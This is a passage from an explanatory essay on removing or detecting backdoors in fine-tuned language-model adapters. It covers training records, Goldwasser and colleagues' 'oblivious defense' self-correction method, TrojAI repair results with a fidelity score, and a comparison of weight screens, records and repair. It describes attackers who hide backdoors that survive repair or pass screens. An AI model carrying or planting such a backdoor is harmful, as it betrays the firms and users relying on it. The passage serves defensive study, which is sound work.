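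A record is still valuable because it leaves a weight-side attacker with little more power than a data-side attacker. The uploader now risks exposure by making large edits to the weights by hand or training on a second, secret dataset. An auditor who can read the file also has a much better idea of what to ask the fine-tune. Deriving the seed from the data removes most of the control over random numbers that an attacker has in the white-box undetectability theorems. Some control remains because Choi and colleagues let the developer add a 32-bit number, which gives the developer about 4 billion seeds to choose from.

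### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), two of whom had helped prove those theorems, ask whether a defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 47 + 85, you pick a random number, say 30, and run the program on 47 + 30 and 85 − 30, which gives 77 and 55. You then run it on 77 + 55 and get 32, which is correct. An error planted at 47 + 85 would have had no effect, because you never ran the program on that input. All three outputs are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and repeating this with new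 random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely.

An attacker would place errors deliberately, so a defence against backdoors has to choose its questions more carefully. Suppose a model should compute 3x + 2 but has a planted wrong answer at x = 1. The defender queries two other points, say x = 4 and x = 6, gets 14 and 20, and extends the straight line through them back to x = 1 to get 5. When the model takes many input variables, the defender chooses pairs of points that lie on a line with the input of interest, so that each point on its own looks like a random input. A model that is accurate on nearly all inputs will usually answer both correctly. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

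Goldwasser and colleagues define success by comparing the repaired model with a clean one. Let G be the distribution of models that the procedure produces from a suspect model f, and let G* be a distribution of clean models that the defender defines without reference to f. The strongest version of the guarantee is that

total variation distance between G and G* ≤ ν(s)

for every sufficiently accurate f, where ν(s) is negligible and s is a security setting that the defender can raise. The attacker's choice of f therefore has almost no influence on the result. The defender can check the accuracy of f on a sample of correctly labelled examples. But the defender has to assume that the correct answers follow a suitably simple pattern, and the guarantee fails if they don't.

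The procedure must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a replacement. The proofs cover three classes of pattern, where n is the number of inputs to the function.

| Correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Saving over learning from scratch | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree | A complete clean model | Polynomial time for trees of depth log n, where the standard method takes longer | For those trees, f may be wrong on at most about 1/n² of inputs |
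| A linear function | One clean answer at a time | No labelled examples, compared with about n | Small errors in f can grow by a factor of 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d | One clean answer at a time | No labelled examples, compared with a number that grows exponentially with d | Small errors in f can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ |

A Fourier coefficient measures how closely a yes/no function tracks whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, every nonzero coefficient is fairly large. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which coefficients matter, then estimates their values from correctly labelled examples, so none of the attacker's values end up in the new model.

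The restrictions are severe. For a model with n = 1,000 input variables, and ignoring constants, the decision-tree result requires the model to be wrong in at most one case in a million. In the linear case, small errors can grow 20,000-fold. A refined method reduces the growth to about n^(9/10), or roughly 500-fold before constants, if the noise in the correct labels is benign and the defender has labelled examples. For a polynomial of degree 3, errors can grow by a factor of around 7 × 10¹¹.

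These methods only query the model, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights. They also protect inputs that the attacker chooses, whereas the game Christiano and colleagues study depends on a random trigger. But nobody has shown that good answers to prompts follow any of these patterns, and nobody knows how to work out the right reply to one request from a model's replies to random, unrelated ones. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

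### Repair in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested repair methods without guarantees on real models. The organisers gave each team a mixture of clean and backdoored models, sometimes with a little data. The teams returned altered models, and the organisers measured them on ordinary and triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues describe the main score, called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × U₁/U₀

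A is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, and U is the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after repair. If a repair cuts attack success from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 60% to 54%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A repair that removes 72% of the original attack success and leaves accuracy unchanged gets the same score, so a buyer needs to see both factors.

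In a round on image classifiers, the methods differed widely.

| Method | Attack success after repair | Backdoored models' accuracy on ordinary images | Clean models' accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both) |

Pruning noticeably damaged clean models. The two better methods leave the weights unchanged and work while the model runs, so a user has to keep them in place. They were also trained on 288 example classifiers, half of them backdoored, and may do worse on an unfamiliar attack.

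Language models were harder to repair. The best fidelity on the leaderboard was 0.52, with accuracy measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Even that figure overstates how well the method works, because the first factor counts as 1 for a clean model, so leaving a clean model untouched earns a perfect score. The best entry appears to have left the backdoors working on about 66% of triggered inputs, with an MMLU score of 58%. Another entry reduced attack success to about 41%, but its MMLU score was 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

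Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved because the methods reduce the threat without guaranteeing that nothing remains, and stronger repairs can damage normal performance. The organisers could calculate attack success because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A firm that downloads an adapter lacks that knowledge, so it can measure how much accuracy a repair has lost but not how much of the attack it has removed.

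### Choosing between records, repair and a weight screen

| | Weight screen | Verified training record | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a provider needs | Labelled adapters for each base model | Its own files, if it keeps them | Usually some clean data, and tests for lost ability |
| What a downloading firm needs | The same, or a screen built by someone else | The uploader's data, checkpoints and settings, or a proof | The same as a provider |
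| Main cost | Collecting the labelled adapters | Storage and replay, or proving | Computing, and some of the model's ability |
| Attacker it leaves unchecked | One who designs a fine-tune to pass the screen | One who puts the harm in the declared data | One whose backdoor survives the repair |

A provider can keep a training record with little extra work because it runs the training itself. It doesn't need proof of its own run, and a weight screen adds little to what it already knows about where the weights came from. The remaining problem is an attacker who works through the training data, so extra effort is probably more useful for checking the training file and questioning the finished model.

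A firm that downloads an adapter can get a training record only if the uploader cooperates. A hub could require records for every adapter, but honest uploaders with private data would then have to disclose it to an auditor or pay for proofs. Repair doesn't need the uploader's cooperation, and a firm could try it on an adapter that has already passed a weight screen. Given TrojAI's results for language models, though, the firm shouldn't treat the repaired adapter as clean.

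Discarding the adapter and training a new one is the only repair here that reliably removes whatever the uploader put in the weights. This costs around $120, which a firm with suitable data can often afford. Many firms download adapters because they lack that data, but they could ask the uploader for the training file instead of the weights. Like the provider, they would then have a file to inspect and control over the training run.
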